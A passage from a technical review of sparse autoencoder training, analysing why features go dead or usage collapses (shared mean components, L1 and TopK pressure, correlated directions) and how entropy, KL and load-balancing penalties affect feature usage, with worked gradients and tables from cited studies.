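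Setting $t_k = 0$ gives the version for ReLU without TopK. For $m = 8{,}192$, $k = 64$ and $N = 100{,}000$, the TopK formula gives 84% dead features at $\gamma = 3$ and 98.4% at $\gamma = 15$. At $\gamma = 15$, only about 135 features are live and 64 of them fire on each input, so the average live feature fires on nearly half of all inputs.

The formula agrees with measurements on real activations. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, covering text, images, proteins and genomes, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the fraction of features that TopK left silent at the start. Subtracting the mean was a more direct test. It lowered the initial dead fraction from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, and from 83% to almost nothing on the protein model ESM3. This is strong evidence that the shared component causes the dead features, because subtracting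 the mean removes that component and leaves the variation between inputs unchanged. The experiments counted dead features, not usage shares, so the link to usage collapse rests on the derivation.

This cause affects language models less. GPT-2 has a $\gamma$ below 1, and Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead features on every language model in their main comparison. But in one layer of ModernBERT, a text encoder, 55% of features were dead at the start without centring.

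Training can bring some inactive features into use. In synthetic runs at $\gamma = 20$, features whose scores were positive but too low to reach the top $k$ began to fire within about 200,000 steps. The always-active features first raised their activations to reconstruct the mean, then lowered them, which let others into the top $k$. However, some features' scores fell below zero in the same process, and features with negative scores on every input recover only if the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ learns the mean.

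The offset learns slowly because the active features reconstruct the mean first, removing the error that would have trained the offset. The features learn faster because encoder gradients, unlike offset gradients, grow with the size of the input. When Simon and colleagues froze all the features at $\gamma = 20$, the offset reached about 99% of the mean in 120,000 steps. When the features trained alongside it, the offset had reached only about 87% after a million steps. At $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75–90% of features were still dead after two million steps.

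### Sparsity pressure before features are useful

An L1 penalty can silence features even when the inputs share no large component. For a feature that fires, the gradient of the full loss with respect to its encoder offset is $\lambda - 2\,d_i\cdot r$. Early in training $d_i$ is close to random, so $d_i \cdot r$ averages about zero and the penalty $\lambda$ dominates. Each firing therefore lowers the offset a little on average. Once the feature's score is negative on every input, it gets no gradient from the penalty or the reconstruction error, so the reconstruction error can no longer bring it back.

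Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported that most features in the company's very wide SAEs fired extremely rarely and had no obvious meaning. The interpretability team proposed that the L1 penalty had suppressed these features before they learned a useful decoder direction. Their encoder vectors also pointed in almost the same direction. The team attributed this to weights on neurons whose input to the SAE was nearly constant. Those weights acted as an extra negative offset. The team described all of this as preliminary.

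Simon and colleagues later isolated the effect of the penalty by mean-centring ReLU SAEs so that no feature was dead at the start. They trained the SAEs on a layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, and with an L1 weight of 0.1, about 80% of the features died during training. In other runs on synthetic data, too high a learning rate alone raised the share of dead features from near zero to over 90%.

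Arpit and colleagues prove that, for autoencoders on data with zero mean and equal variance in every direction, a feature's average score falls at a training step if the penalty's gradient on its offset exceeds $2\sigma_r\sqrt{d}\,\|w_i\|$. Here $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the reconstruction error in each coordinate. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the proof assumes normally distributed errors.

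In a TopK SAE, a small $k$ creates the corresponding pressure. MacMillan and Ouellette found that their weather-model SAEs with lower $k$ needed much more data to revive dead features, especially with large dictionaries, and some never revived them all. For the sparsest SAEs, a wider dictionary made no measurable difference to validation error. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the dead features may be the reason.

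Sparsity pressure reduces the number of live features without requiring every input to use the same ones. It probably favours features with common directions, because these reduce the error often enough to offset the penalty. The form of the penalty also matters. Anthropic tried one that, unlike L1, levels off for strong activations, and got many more high-frequency features, some of which fired on more than 10% of inputs. Penalising strong activations may therefore help limit dense features. This does not seem to be the whole explanation, because a heavier version of the new penalty did not remove them.

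### The error that a collapsed SAE has to accept

Reconstruction works against collapse, and the strength of its opposition depends on the data. If the same $k$ features fire on every input, all reconstructions lie in one flat $k$-dimensional subspace, like the plane of code A. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the $k$-dimensional subspace with the smallest mean squared distance to the data. If $v_1 \ge v_2 \ge \dots \ge v_d$ are the variances along the principal components, the collapsed SAE's error satisfies

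$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 \;\ge\; \sum_{j>k} v_j .$$

A collapsed SAE can reach this bound on a finite dataset. If $k$ features fire on every input, ReLU leaves their values unchanged, and the SAE acts as a linear autoencoder with $k$ hidden units. With large enough encoder offsets, such a network can reproduce PCA exactly. An SAE that has not collapsed can do better, because it can use a different subspace for each input.

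How much better depends on the spread of the variances. The table gives the most variance a fully collapsed SAE could explain with $d = 512$ and $k = 32$.

| Variance of the $j$-th component | Largest share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| The same for all $j$ | 6% |
| Proportional to $1/j$ | 60% |
| Proportional to $1/j^2$ | 98% |

In the last case, using the rest of the dictionary can reduce the error by at most 2% of the variance, so the reconstruction loss does little to prevent collapse. In the first case, collapse leaves almost all of the variance unexplained.

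Concentrated variance also makes it harder for most features to fire. In the genomic model Evo1, 4 of 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance. Only features aligned with those few components get scores that vary much, and they take most of the places in the top $k$. Simon and colleagues found that 73% of features were dead at the start even after centring, and about 58% after training. That left more than 3,000 of the 8,192 features live, which is far from complete collapse. Rescaling the components to equal variance before training left no features dead at the start.

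A low effective rank is a warning sign. Effective rank is calculated like the effective number of features, but from each component's share of the variance. When it was below roughly 2% of the number of dimensions, centring alone left many features dead.

The PCA bound measures how much error collapse causes, but it does not show whether training avoids collapse. Even if a silent feature could remove a large error, it gets no gradient from that error. A badly initialized SAE can therefore collapse even on data where collapse causes a very large error.

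### Correlated directions and feature starvation

Another explanation, from Chaudhry and colleagues, is that features go unused because the decoder directions are too similar to one another. They start from the LASSO, a regression method that finds the best sparse code for each input separately by minimising $\tfrac12\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\|z\|_1$, where the columns of $D$ are the decoder directions. An SAE's encoder has to approximate that solution with a single linear layer and a ReLU.

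An encoder has difficulty computing the best code when feature directions nearly coincide. Two features with a cosine similarity of 0.99 can describe almost the same inputs, so a tiny change in $x$ can move the best code from one to the other. If both features are active and the penalty is ignored, an input change of length 1 can move their activations by as much as 10, compared with at most 1 for perpendicular directions. An encoder needs very large weights to reproduce such changes. Chaudhry and colleagues infer that training instead drives the scores of these features below zero, where ReLU's zero gradient keeps them.

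The last step, from an unstable best code to dead features, is the weak point of the argument, because no theorem in the study connects the two. TopK SAEs also don't minimise an L1 penalty. For them the study gives a simpler account, in which correlated features compete on raw score and the same few dominant ones keep being selected.

The proposed remedy is the adaptive elastic net SAE, or AEN-SAE. It adds a squared penalty to a weighted L1 penalty:

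$$\tfrac12\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\sum_i w_i\,z_i + \lambda_2\|z\|_2^2, \qquad w_i = \mathrm{clip}\!\left[\left(\frac{\bar z_{\text{ref}}}{\bar z_i+\epsilon}\right)^{a},\,0.01,\,10\right].$$

Here $w_i$ is a penalty weight (no longer a row of the encoder), $\bar z_i$ is a running average of feature $i$'s activation, and $\bar z_{\text{ref}}$ is the mean of that average over the most active features (the top 5% in the Llama runs). With $a = 0.5$, a feature at a quarter of the reference level has weight 2, and one at a hundredth has weight 10, the maximum. Very active features have low weights, which is meant to reduce shrinkage.

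The squared penalty limits how fast the best code can change with the input. The study proves that when the dictionary and weights are fixed, an input change of length 1 moves the best code by at most $1/(2\sqrt{2\lambda_2})$. With the value used on Llama, $\lambda_2 = 10^{-4}$, this limit is about 35. The factor for the two features with cosine similarity 0.99 is only 10, so the limit restricts the code only in more extreme cases.

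Chaudhry and colleagues compared AEN-SAEs with TopK on synthetic data and two language models. Explained variance is the fraction of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures.

| Data and approximate L0 | Dead, TopK | Dead, AEN | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, AEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.470 | 0.507 |
| Synthetic, 32 | 96.5% | 41.0% | 0.547 | 0.665 |
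| Pythia 70M, 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia 70M, 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Pythia 70M, 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.904 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.580 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

These runs used synthetic data with 1,024 true directions in 256 dimensions, 16 of them active on each input. Each direction combined a random vector of its own with one vector shared by all directions. The table shows results for an average similarity of 0.9 between directions. When the directions were independent, all the methods worked reasonably well.

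The TopK SAEs seem to have collapsed almost completely. At $k = 16$, only about 24 features were alive. A fully collapsed SAE fires the same $k$ features on every input, so it can't explain more variance than PCA with $k$ components. The data were constructed with about 41% of the variance along the common vector and the rest spread fairly evenly over the other dimensions, so PCA would explain about 48% of the variance with 16 components and 55% with 32. The TopK SAEs explained about as much, 47.0% at $k = 16$ and 54.7% at $k = 32$. The AEN-SAE explained 66.5% at an L0 near 32, more than any SAE that fires the same 32 features on every input could.

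A large mean in the data, rather than correlation between directions, may have caused this collapse. All the coefficients are positive, between 1 and 3, so the common parts of the 16 active directions add up. The resulting mean has a length of about 30, against 3.4 for the variation around it, which makes $\gamma$ about 9. With 100,000 inputs, the formula of Simon and colleagues then predicts that about 95% of features are dead at the start under TopK with $k = 16$, and about 32% under ReLU alone. The measured values after training were 97.7% for TopK and 41% for the AEN-SAE, which uses ReLU. With independent directions, $\gamma$ is only about 0.1, so the experiment raised the correlation and the shared mean together and can't separate their effects.

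**Pythia 70M.** The best evidence about usage comes from SAEs with 4,096 features at L0 near 128, trained with three random seeds.

| Measure | TopK | AEN-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.903 | 0.670 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.755 | 0.899 |
| Effective number of features | about 530 | about 1,770 |
| Share of firings in the top 10% of features | 86.1% | 48.2% |

The top 10% of features, about 410, fired on 27% of tokens on average in the TopK SAE and 15% in the AEN-SAE. TopK usage was clearly concentrated but had not fully collapsed, because the effective number of features was still about four times L0.

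The more even usage came with worse reconstruction. Unexplained variance rose from 9.6% to 14.6%. The AEN-SAE's reconstructions had 88% of the original activations' total magnitude, compared with 95% for TopK, although the method is partly meant to reduce shrinkage. At L0 near 16, TopK had both fewer dead features and better reconstruction.

The SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B had 131,072 features, and the AEN-SAE lost much more reconstruction accuracy. At L0 near 32, it explained 19.9% of the variance, while TopK explained 50.5%. Chaudhry and colleagues describe the TopK solution as a collapse onto a small, highly redundant set of features, but their published comparison for Llama doesn't include a Gini coefficient or entropy. Even with 88% of features dead, about 15,700 remained, and the average live feature fired on about 0.2% of tokens.

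The redundancy claim rests partly on the most similar pair of directions, one pair among more than eight billion. The study also reports the 90th percentile of similarity but interprets it inconsistently, counting a higher value in the AEN-SAE's favor for Pythia and a lower value in its favor for Llama.

### Which part of the method spreads usage?

Chaudhry and colleagues describe their L1 weights in two opposite ways. Their formula gives a large penalty to features with low average activation and a small one to very active features, and the passage introducing the method matches it. But when they explain the Pythia results, they attribute the more even usage to heavier penalties on highly active features. An appendix repeats this explanation and adds that little-used features get lower penalties.

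The second description would explain the more even usage, but it contradicts the formula. The printed weights strengthen the feedback loop, because a feature that fires less gets a larger penalty and then fires even less. The study acknowledges this risk for features that are inactive early in training. Anthropic also saw more high-frequency features after relaxing the penalty on strong activations, so the printed weights are unlikely to have lowered the Gini coefficient. Either the code differs from the formula or something else made usage more even.

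The squared penalty is one possible explanation. If two features share a direction, reconstructing an amount $A$ with one of them incurs a penalty of $\lambda_2 A^2$. Splitting $A$ equally between them halves the penalty, which favours using both. On Pythia, the squared penalty with an unweighted L1 penalty gave dense codes with L0 above 200, while runs with the adaptive weights but no squared penalty often collapsed. Neither variant shows the effect of the weights at a matched L0. Dropping TopK's ranking step could also matter, but the usage comparison doesn't include a plain L1 SAE, which would reveal its effect.

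The TopK baseline also lacked AuxK, an extra loss that trains dead features on the remaining reconstruction error. Chaudhry and colleagues left it out to equalise compute and to test whether an SAE could work without such aids. Gao and colleagues found that AuxK removed almost all dead features by the end of training, so the dead-feature columns compare the AEN-SAE with a weaker TopK method than the one they proposed.

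The omission matters less for the Gini result on Pythia, where only 12% of the TopK features were dead. If the other 88% had fired equally often, the Gini coefficient would have been 0.12 instead of 0.903. Most of the inequality was therefore among live features, which AuxK does not train directly.

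## How is an entropy penalty meant to spread usage?

The usual entropy penalty lowers the loss as usage entropy rises, so it directly discourages unequal usage across all features, live or dead. But researchers give similar names to loss terms based on a different entropy, and at least one method for language-model activations uses the opposite sign.

### Which entropy, and which sign?

A code that is sparse on each input but varied across inputs has low per-input entropy and high usage entropy, so the loss should add per-input entropy and subtract usage entropy.

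Lowering per-input entropy alone does not prevent collapse and can make it worse. If training moved all of code A's activation onto feature 1, per-input entropy and usage entropy would both fall from 1 bit to 0, and the whole dataset would depend on a single feature.

*An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Variance-Invariance-Covariance Regularization* (Shwartz-Ziv, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) describes the same danger in image networks trained without labels, which learn to give two altered copies of an image similar representations. In supervised learning the labels are fixed, so their entropy is constant and doesn't affect training. Without labels, the network produces both the prediction and its target, so it can reduce the error by giving every image the same representation.

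The method with the opposite sign comes from Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. Their autoencoder has hidden units that are either 0 or 1, and its loss includes the term

$$-\sum_i f_i\log_2 f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the firing frequency of unit $i$ within a batch. The formula resembles usage entropy, but it uses raw frequencies instead of shares that sum to one. Each unit's contribution is zero at a frequency of 0, rises to a peak at $1/e$ (about 37%), and returns to zero at a frequency of 1. Minimising the sum therefore makes rare units rarer, and it pushes units above 37% towards firing on every input.

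The table compares the quantities for the three toy codes, with equal activations.

| | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage entropy | 1 bit | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| Per-input entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Usage entropy minus per-input entropy | 0 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Batch term of Cho and colleagues | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Code A has the lowest possible value of the batch term, even though it has collapsed completely. Cho and colleagues also penalise covariance between units, but code A avoids that penalty too, because units that never change have no covariance. Only the reconstruction loss discourages code A. It does so strongly in a binary autoencoder, because a unit that is always 1 adds the same vector to every reconstruction, and every input would have the same reconstruction under code A.

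Cho and colleagues chose the sign of the entropy term deliberately, because they want each unit to fire on few inputs. They report that their autoencoder avoids dense features and yields more interpretable features than the methods they compared it with, and they credit both the entropy term and a rescaling of the activations. Their result is therefore not evidence for a penalty that raises usage entropy, although both methods compute an entropy from batch averages.

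### Mutual information between inputs and features

Subtracting the average per-input entropy from the usage entropy gives a mutual information. Suppose input $b$ selects one feature at random, choosing feature $j$ with probability $\pi_{bj}$, and let $p_j$ be the average of $\pi_{bj}$ over a batch of $B$ inputs. Then

$$I = H(p) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} H(\pi_b) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_b\,\|\,p).$$

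The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_b\|p) = \sum_j \pi_{bj}\log(\pi_{bj}/p_j)$, measures how much input $b$'s probabilities differ from the average, and is zero when they are equal. *A Tutorial on Discriminative Clustering and Mutual Information* (2025) derives this form for clustering, where $j$ is a cluster instead of a feature. The mutual information is zero exactly when the cluster and the input are independent.

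The third row of the table shows the mutual information for each toy code. In code A, learning that feature 1 was selected leaves all four inputs equally likely, so the mutual information is 0 bits. In code B, any selected feature identifies the input, which gives 2 bits. In code C, feature 1 gives no information and any other feature gives 2 bits, for an average of 1 bit.

With $k$ equal activations, per-input entropy is $\log k$, which is also the minimum usage entropy. Mutual information is then the usage entropy minus this minimum.

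The objective is older than SAEs. *Generalised Mutual Information for Discriminative Clustering* (2022) traces its use in training clustering models to work from 1992. *Learning Discrete Representations via Information Maximizing Self-Augmented Training* (2017) explains its two parts for neural networks that cluster data: raising the entropy of the average assignment makes cluster sizes more even, and lowering the entropy of individual assignments makes each one less ambiguous.

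Image generation later adopted the same pair of terms. *Language Model Beats Diffusion* introduced lookup-free quantisation, which turns each part of an image or video into a code by taking the signs of a short list of numbers. With 18 numbers there are $2^{18}$, or 262,144, possible codes. *Language Model Beats Diffusion* (2023) adds what it calls an entropy penalty,

$$\mathbb{E}[H(q(\mathbf z))] - H[\mathbb{E}(q(\mathbf z))],$$

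where $q(\mathbf z)$ is the code assignment. This is the mutual information with its sign reversed, so minimising it raises usage entropy.

The usage part works only if it is calculated over whole codes rather than individual signs. If two signs always agree, each can be positive half the time even though only two of their four combinations occur. For codebooks larger than $2^{18}$, this calculation needs too much memory, so *Language Model Beats Diffusion* approximates it with groups of signs.

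*Open-MAGVIT2* (2024), an open reimplementation, reports that all $2^{18}$ codes were used. It attributes this to lookup-free quantisation as a whole, so the figure does not show how much the entropy penalty contributed.

*GigaTok* (2025) tested this more directly by training an image quantiser with 2.9 billion parameters. With the recipe that had worked for a model with 622 million parameters, training failed to converge and codebook usage stayed low. With the two-part penalty added, usage rose quickly and training converged. This is good evidence that the penalty can raise usage in a large image model, although the training runs compared were all at one model size.

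*wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) uses only the usage part. It trains a speech model that selects one entry from each of two codebooks of 320 entries. A diversity loss raises the entropy of the average softmax distribution in each codebook. The loss has no term for per-input entropy because the model already makes a hard choice by adding random noise to the scores and taking the largest.

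In their code, Baevski and colleagues maximise perplexity, $e^H$, instead of entropy, $H$, and they call the two equivalent. Both have the same optimum, but the gradient of $e^H$ is $e^H$ times the gradient of $H$. The entropy gradient is therefore multiplied by 200 for a codebook with 200 effective entries but by only 2 for one with 2, so the push is relatively weak when few entries are in use.

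High mutual information does not guarantee that similar inputs share features. *A Tutorial on Discriminative Clustering and Mutual Information* gives an example with points drawn from three groups, where training could set each point's cluster probabilities freely. Maximising mutual information produced clusters that matched none of the groups, because nothing tied a point's cluster to its position. In an SAE, the entropy penalty does not prevent assignments this arbitrary, but the reconstruction loss and the encoder, which computes features from the input, should.

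### The penalty and its gradient

Firing counts cannot serve directly as a training loss, because a small change in a feature's score usually leaves the count unchanged and the gradient is zero. The usual substitute is a soft usage share. Let $s_{bj}$ be feature $j$'s score on input $b$, before ReLU or TopK. Then

$$\pi_{bj} = \frac{e^{s_{bj}}}{\sum_i e^{s_{bi}}}, \qquad p_j = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\pi_{bj}.$$

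The softmax gives every feature a positive share on every input, and $p_j$ averages those shares over the batch. With $\lambda$ now standing for the entropy coefficient, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{use}} = \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j\log p_j = -\lambda H(p).$$

Minimising it maximises usage entropy. If $u$ is the uniform distribution, with $1/m$ for every feature, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,u) = \sum_j p_j\log(m\,p_j) = \log m + \sum_j p_j\log p_j.$$

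The penalty therefore equals $\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\|u)$ minus the constant $\lambda\log m$, so it has the same gradient as the KL term. The KL form makes it explicit that the penalty is lowest when every feature has an equal share. *Parametric Information Maximization for Generalized Category Discovery* (2022) writes the usage term for image classification in this form.

The gradient follows from the chain rule. Changing $p_i$ changes the loss at the rate $\lambda(\log p_i + 1)$. Changing the score $s_{bj}$ changes $p_i$ at the rate $\pi_{bi}(\delta_{ij} - \pi_{bj})/B$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying these and summing over $i$ cancels the $+1$ terms and leaves

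$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{use}}}{\partial s_{bj}} = \frac{\lambda}{B}\,\pi_{bj}\left(\log p_j - \sum_i \pi_{bi}\log p_i\right).$$

The bracket compares the log share of feature $j$ with the average log share of the features that input $b$ uses. If feature $j$'s log share is above that average, the gradient is positive and training lowers the feature's score on this input; if it is below, training raises the score. For each input, the gradients sum to zero over the features, so the penalty moves probability from common features to rare ones without lowering all the scores together.

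### Why silent features may stay silent

The factor $\pi_{bj}$ weakens the penalty for the features that most need it. Suppose typical features have a soft share of $p_0$, and one feature scores $\Delta$ below them on every input. Its share is $p_0e^{-\Delta}$, and the bracket is about $-\Delta$. The upward push on its score, summed over the batch, is then

$$\lambda\,p_0\,\Delta\,e^{-\Delta}.$$

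The push is largest at a gap of $\Delta = 1$. It falls to 9% of that maximum at a gap of 5, about 0.1% at 10, and about one nine-millionth at 20.

Gaps this large can arise when all inputs share a large component. In the earlier example, where a coordinate was close to 1,000, the gap between the two features was 20. The softmax penalty therefore has almost no direct effect on silent features in the worst form of collapse at initialisation.

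The optimiser can partly compensate for a small gradient. Adam, which both Baevski and Cho used, divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. A silent feature gets no reconstruction gradient, so even a tiny but steady gradient from the penalty can produce a normal step. Adam also adds a small constant to the divisor, by default $10^{-8}$, which limits this effect. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $p_0 = 1/32$, the gradient on the feature's encoder offset is about $1.4\times10^{-6}$ at a gap of 10, large enough for a nearly full step. At a gap of 20 it is $1.3\times10^{-10}$, and the step shrinks to about 1% of its usual size. These are calculations, not measurements from an SAE, but they show that whether a small gradient can revive a feature depends partly on the optimiser.

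The penalty also gives no gradient to the decoder. It can raise a silent feature's score until the feature fires, but the feature's direction stays where earlier training left it. The reconstruction loss begins to train that direction only once the feature fires.

A trainer could instead calculate shares from the activations left after ReLU or TopK, setting $\pi_{bj} = z_{bj}/\sum_i z_{bi}$. This makes the shares reflect what the SAE uses in reconstruction. It also removes the remaining push on silent features altogether. For an active feature, the gradient with respect to its activation is

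$$\frac{\lambda}{B\sum_i z_{bi}}\left(\log p_j - \sum_i\pi_{bi}\log p_i\right),$$

and for an inactive one, ReLU or TopK blocks the gradient.

If an SAE activates the same $k$ features on every input and uses them equally, each has $p_j = 1/k$. Then $\log p_j$ equals the average in the bracket, so every active feature's gradient is zero. Inactive features get no gradient either, so the collapsed code is a stationary point of the penalty. Its usage entropy is $\log k$, far below the maximum of $\log m$, but no small change in the weights can improve it. Raising $\lambda$ does not help, because it only scales a gradient that is already zero.

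Suppose that in code A, feature 1 has three times the activation of feature 2 on every input. The usage entropy calculated from activations is then 0.81 bits. The penalty can raise it to at most 1 bit by making the two activations more equal, but the other six features never become active.

In code C, feature 1 has half of all the activation, and the penalty can reduce this share by lowering feature 1's activation and raising its partner's on each input. If reconstruction did not oppose the change, this would continue until feature 1 had a quarter of its partner's activation. All five live features would then have a share of 1/5, and the entropy calculated from activations would be 2.32 bits. But the same features would still fire on each input, with feature 1 firing on all of them, so the usage entropy calculated from firings would still be 2 bits.

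With TopK, the penalty can indirectly bring in a feature from outside a collapsed set when usage within the set is uneven. If it lowers an overused feature's score enough, the feature ranked $k+1$ can enter the top $k$ and begin to learn. Under ReLU alone, features don't compete for places, so switching off one does not switch on another. Some of the revival methods discussed later try to select a feature that would help reconstruction, but the penalty does not do this under either activation.

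### Soft usage and hard usage

Taking a softmax of the raw scores lets gradients reach inactive features, but the penalty then spreads the softmax shares. The SAE selects features by a hard rule, so the features it actually uses can differ completely from what those shares suggest.

Suppose a quantiser has 8 codes and, on every input, gives code 1 a probability of 0.126 and each other code about 0.125. The average distribution has an entropy of 2.99999 bits, so the penalty is almost at its minimum. If the quantiser selects the most probable code, it selects code 1 every time, and the hard usage entropy is 0. A TopK SAE can fail in the same way, because TopK selects the highest scores however small the differences are.

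The penalty's effect depends on the scale of the scores. If the scores on an input differ by no more than 0.01, the softmax shares differ by about 1% at most, so the penalty has almost no unevenness to correct. If they differ by 20, silent features have almost no share. The penalty works best when the scores differ by around 1, and a trainer may need to divide the scores by a constant, called the temperature, to bring the differences into that range.

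*Pushing Toward the Simplex Vertices* (Morita, 2026) tested the mismatch on image autoencoders. In smoothed quantisation, the decoder receives a weighted mixture of codebook entries during training, but only the entry with the largest weight afterwards. Training therefore has to bring each mixture close to one entry while also using the whole codebook. A penalty on the average distribution encourages only the use of the whole codebook, because the average is the same whether each input puts nearly all its weight on its own entry or every input mixes all the entries equally.

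Morita trained models that maximised the perplexity of the average, with and without other measures to sharpen the choice. The table shows two of the three model sizes. "Codes used" is the number of codes the model selected at least once on the ImageNet validation images, and the error is the root mean squared difference from the original image.

| Training method | Codes used, 1,024 codes | Error | Codes used, about 8,200 codes | Error |
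|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity term, plain softmax | 100% | 0.250 | 98.4% | 0.149 |
| Perplexity term, random noise, soft mixtures | 55.0% | 0.224 | 49.8% | 0.320 |
| Perplexity term, random noise, hard choices | 100% | 0.094 | 100% | 0.044 |
| Nearest-neighbour term, plain softmax | 100% | 0.098 | 100% | 0.044 |

With a plain softmax and the perplexity term, the mixtures were almost uniform. In the smaller model, the 75th percentile of per-input perplexity across image positions was 910 out of 1,024, and the 90th was 933. In the larger model, the 75th percentile was 8,186, almost the whole codebook. The decoder had learned to use mixtures of nearly all the codebook entries, so replacing each mixture with its largest entry ruined the reconstruction.

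Most codes were still used in these runs, because small differences between inputs were enough to change which code ranked first. The plain-softmax results therefore show that high usage can accompany useless assignments. Usage itself failed more clearly in the runs with noise and soft mixtures, where half of the codebook was unused although the loss rewarded an even average. The outcome also depended on the architecture. In the third model size, which had only 3 channels at each image position, the model trained with noise and soft mixtures used every code and had an error of 0.049.

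Adding hard choices during training solved both problems. The forward pass used a single entry, and the backward pass used the gradient of the soft probabilities. Morita's own method achieves a similar result without noise. For every code, it finds the inputs in the batch whose mixtures are closest to selecting that code alone and strengthens their selection of it. This sharpens assignments and gives each code some inputs. But the batch must contain enough image positions for every code, which limits the size of a single codebook.

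The binary codes of Ramos and colleagues give a less direct comparison. One of their models divides 1,024 bits into 16 groups of 64 and selects one bit per group. The loss includes the divergence from each group's average softmax distribution to the uniform distribution, while the evaluation measures usage entropy on the selected bits. On 1,000 images of handwritten digits, none of the settings they tried came close to the entropy of random codes. One reason may be the difference between the average softmax probabilities and how often each bit is selected. Reconstruction also worked against the penalty, and the published comparison does not separate the two effects.

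Adding the per-input entropy term would penalise mixtures that include everything, but the term suits a quantiser, which selects one code. In an SAE with $k = 32$, the lowest per-input entropy would put almost all of the softmax share on a single feature, so the penalty would push the other 31 active features down. Ramos and colleagues avoid this conflict by making a separate choice in each of 16 groups. An SAE without such groups would need another target, such as a per-input entropy near $\log k$.

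### The per-feature penalty in early sparse autoencoders

Early sparse autoencoders often used sigmoid units, whose activations lie between 0 and 1, and controlled how much each unit responded across a batch. If $\hat\rho_j$ is unit $j$'s average activation and $\rho$ is a small target such as 0.05, the penalty is

$$\beta\sum_j\left[\rho\log\frac{\rho}{\hat\rho_j} + (1-\rho)\log\frac{1-\rho}{1-\hat\rho_j}\right].$$

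This is also a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but it compares each unit with its own target, not the whole dictionary's shares with a uniform distribution. It therefore controls the total amount of activation as well as its spread. If every activation is 0 or 1, code B's penalty is zero at $\rho = 1/4$, while code A's is infinite because six of its units have an average of zero.

The per-feature penalty also keeps pushing on inactive units. If a unit has the same activation on every input, the gradient with respect to its score on one input is

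$$\frac{\beta}{B}(\hat\rho_j-\rho).$$

As $\hat\rho_j$ approaches zero, the upward push approaches $\beta\rho/B$ instead of disappearing. The difference comes from the order of the distributions in the divergence. This penalty puts the target first, so it grows without limit as a unit's average approaches zero. The usage entropy penalty puts the measured shares first, so a share near zero adds almost nothing to the loss.

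Reversing the softmax penalty in the same way, to $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u\|p)$, would give a gradient of $\lambda(p_j - 1/m)/B$ when all inputs have the same shares. In a dictionary of 32,768 features, the push on a feature with almost no share is then about $\lambda/32{,}768$ over the whole batch. For the gap of 20 in the earlier example, this is more than 20,000 times the push from the ordinary entropy penalty. This comparison follows from the loss formula and doesn't measure how good the revived features would be.

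Neither version of the divergence guarantees a sparse code on each input. If all eight sigmoid units have an activation of 1/4 on every input, the per-feature penalty at $\rho = 1/4$ is zero, even though every input has the same dense code. Similarly, the softmax mixtures in Morita's experiment were nearly the same for every image position. If a ReLU unit is inactive throughout the batch, its gradient is zero, so neither penalty can push it to activate.

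### Load balancing in mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models use a closer relative of TopK. They contain several subnetworks, called experts, and a router that scores the experts and sends each token to the top few. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoopCTR*, use such layers to predict clicks on online products. They define expert collapse as the router sending all tokens to a small subset of experts, which is the counterpart of usage collapse in an SAE. To prevent it, they add a load-balancing loss that encourages even use of the experts.

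A common form of this loss, for $N$ experts, is

$$\alpha N\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j\,p_j,$$

where $f_j$ is the share of routing choices that went to expert $j$, $p_j$ is the average softmax probability, and $\alpha$ is the loss weight. The hard count $f_j$ has no useful gradient, so training treats it as a constant and changes only the probabilities. The gradient is

$$\frac{\alpha N}{B}\,\pi_{bj}\left(f_j-\sum_i\pi_{bi}f_i\right).$$

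This has the same form as the entropy gradient, with the hard share $f_j$ in place of $\log p_j$. In the example where code 1 has a probability of 0.126 and wins every time, with $N = 8$, the load-balancing gradient on its score is $0.88\,\alpha/B$, while the entropy gradient is only $0.001\,\lambda/B$. Load balancing responds to code 1 taking every input, even though the probabilities are almost equal.

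It does not solve the problem of silent features, because its gradient also contains $\pi_{bj}$, so an expert with almost no probability receives almost no gradient. If the router splits all its probability evenly among the same $k$ experts, each has $f_j = 1/k$, and the bracketed term is again zero.

With the same loss, the counts would also be much noisier in a large SAE. A mixture-of-experts layer typically has at most a few hundred experts, each of which receives many tokens per batch. In the Llama SAEs that Chaudhry and colleagues trained, more than a third of features would have $f_j = 0$ in a batch by chance at $k = 32$, even if all features were used equally. A running average over many batches would reduce the noise, but it would respond more slowly when usage began to concentrate.

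## How large should the entropy coefficient be?

No single entropy coefficient suits every SAE. The coefficient sets how much reconstruction error a given gain in entropy is worth, and the units for both vary between codebases. The same value can therefore be negligible in one codebase and overwhelming in another, even if both train the same SAE on the same data.

### Units and scaling

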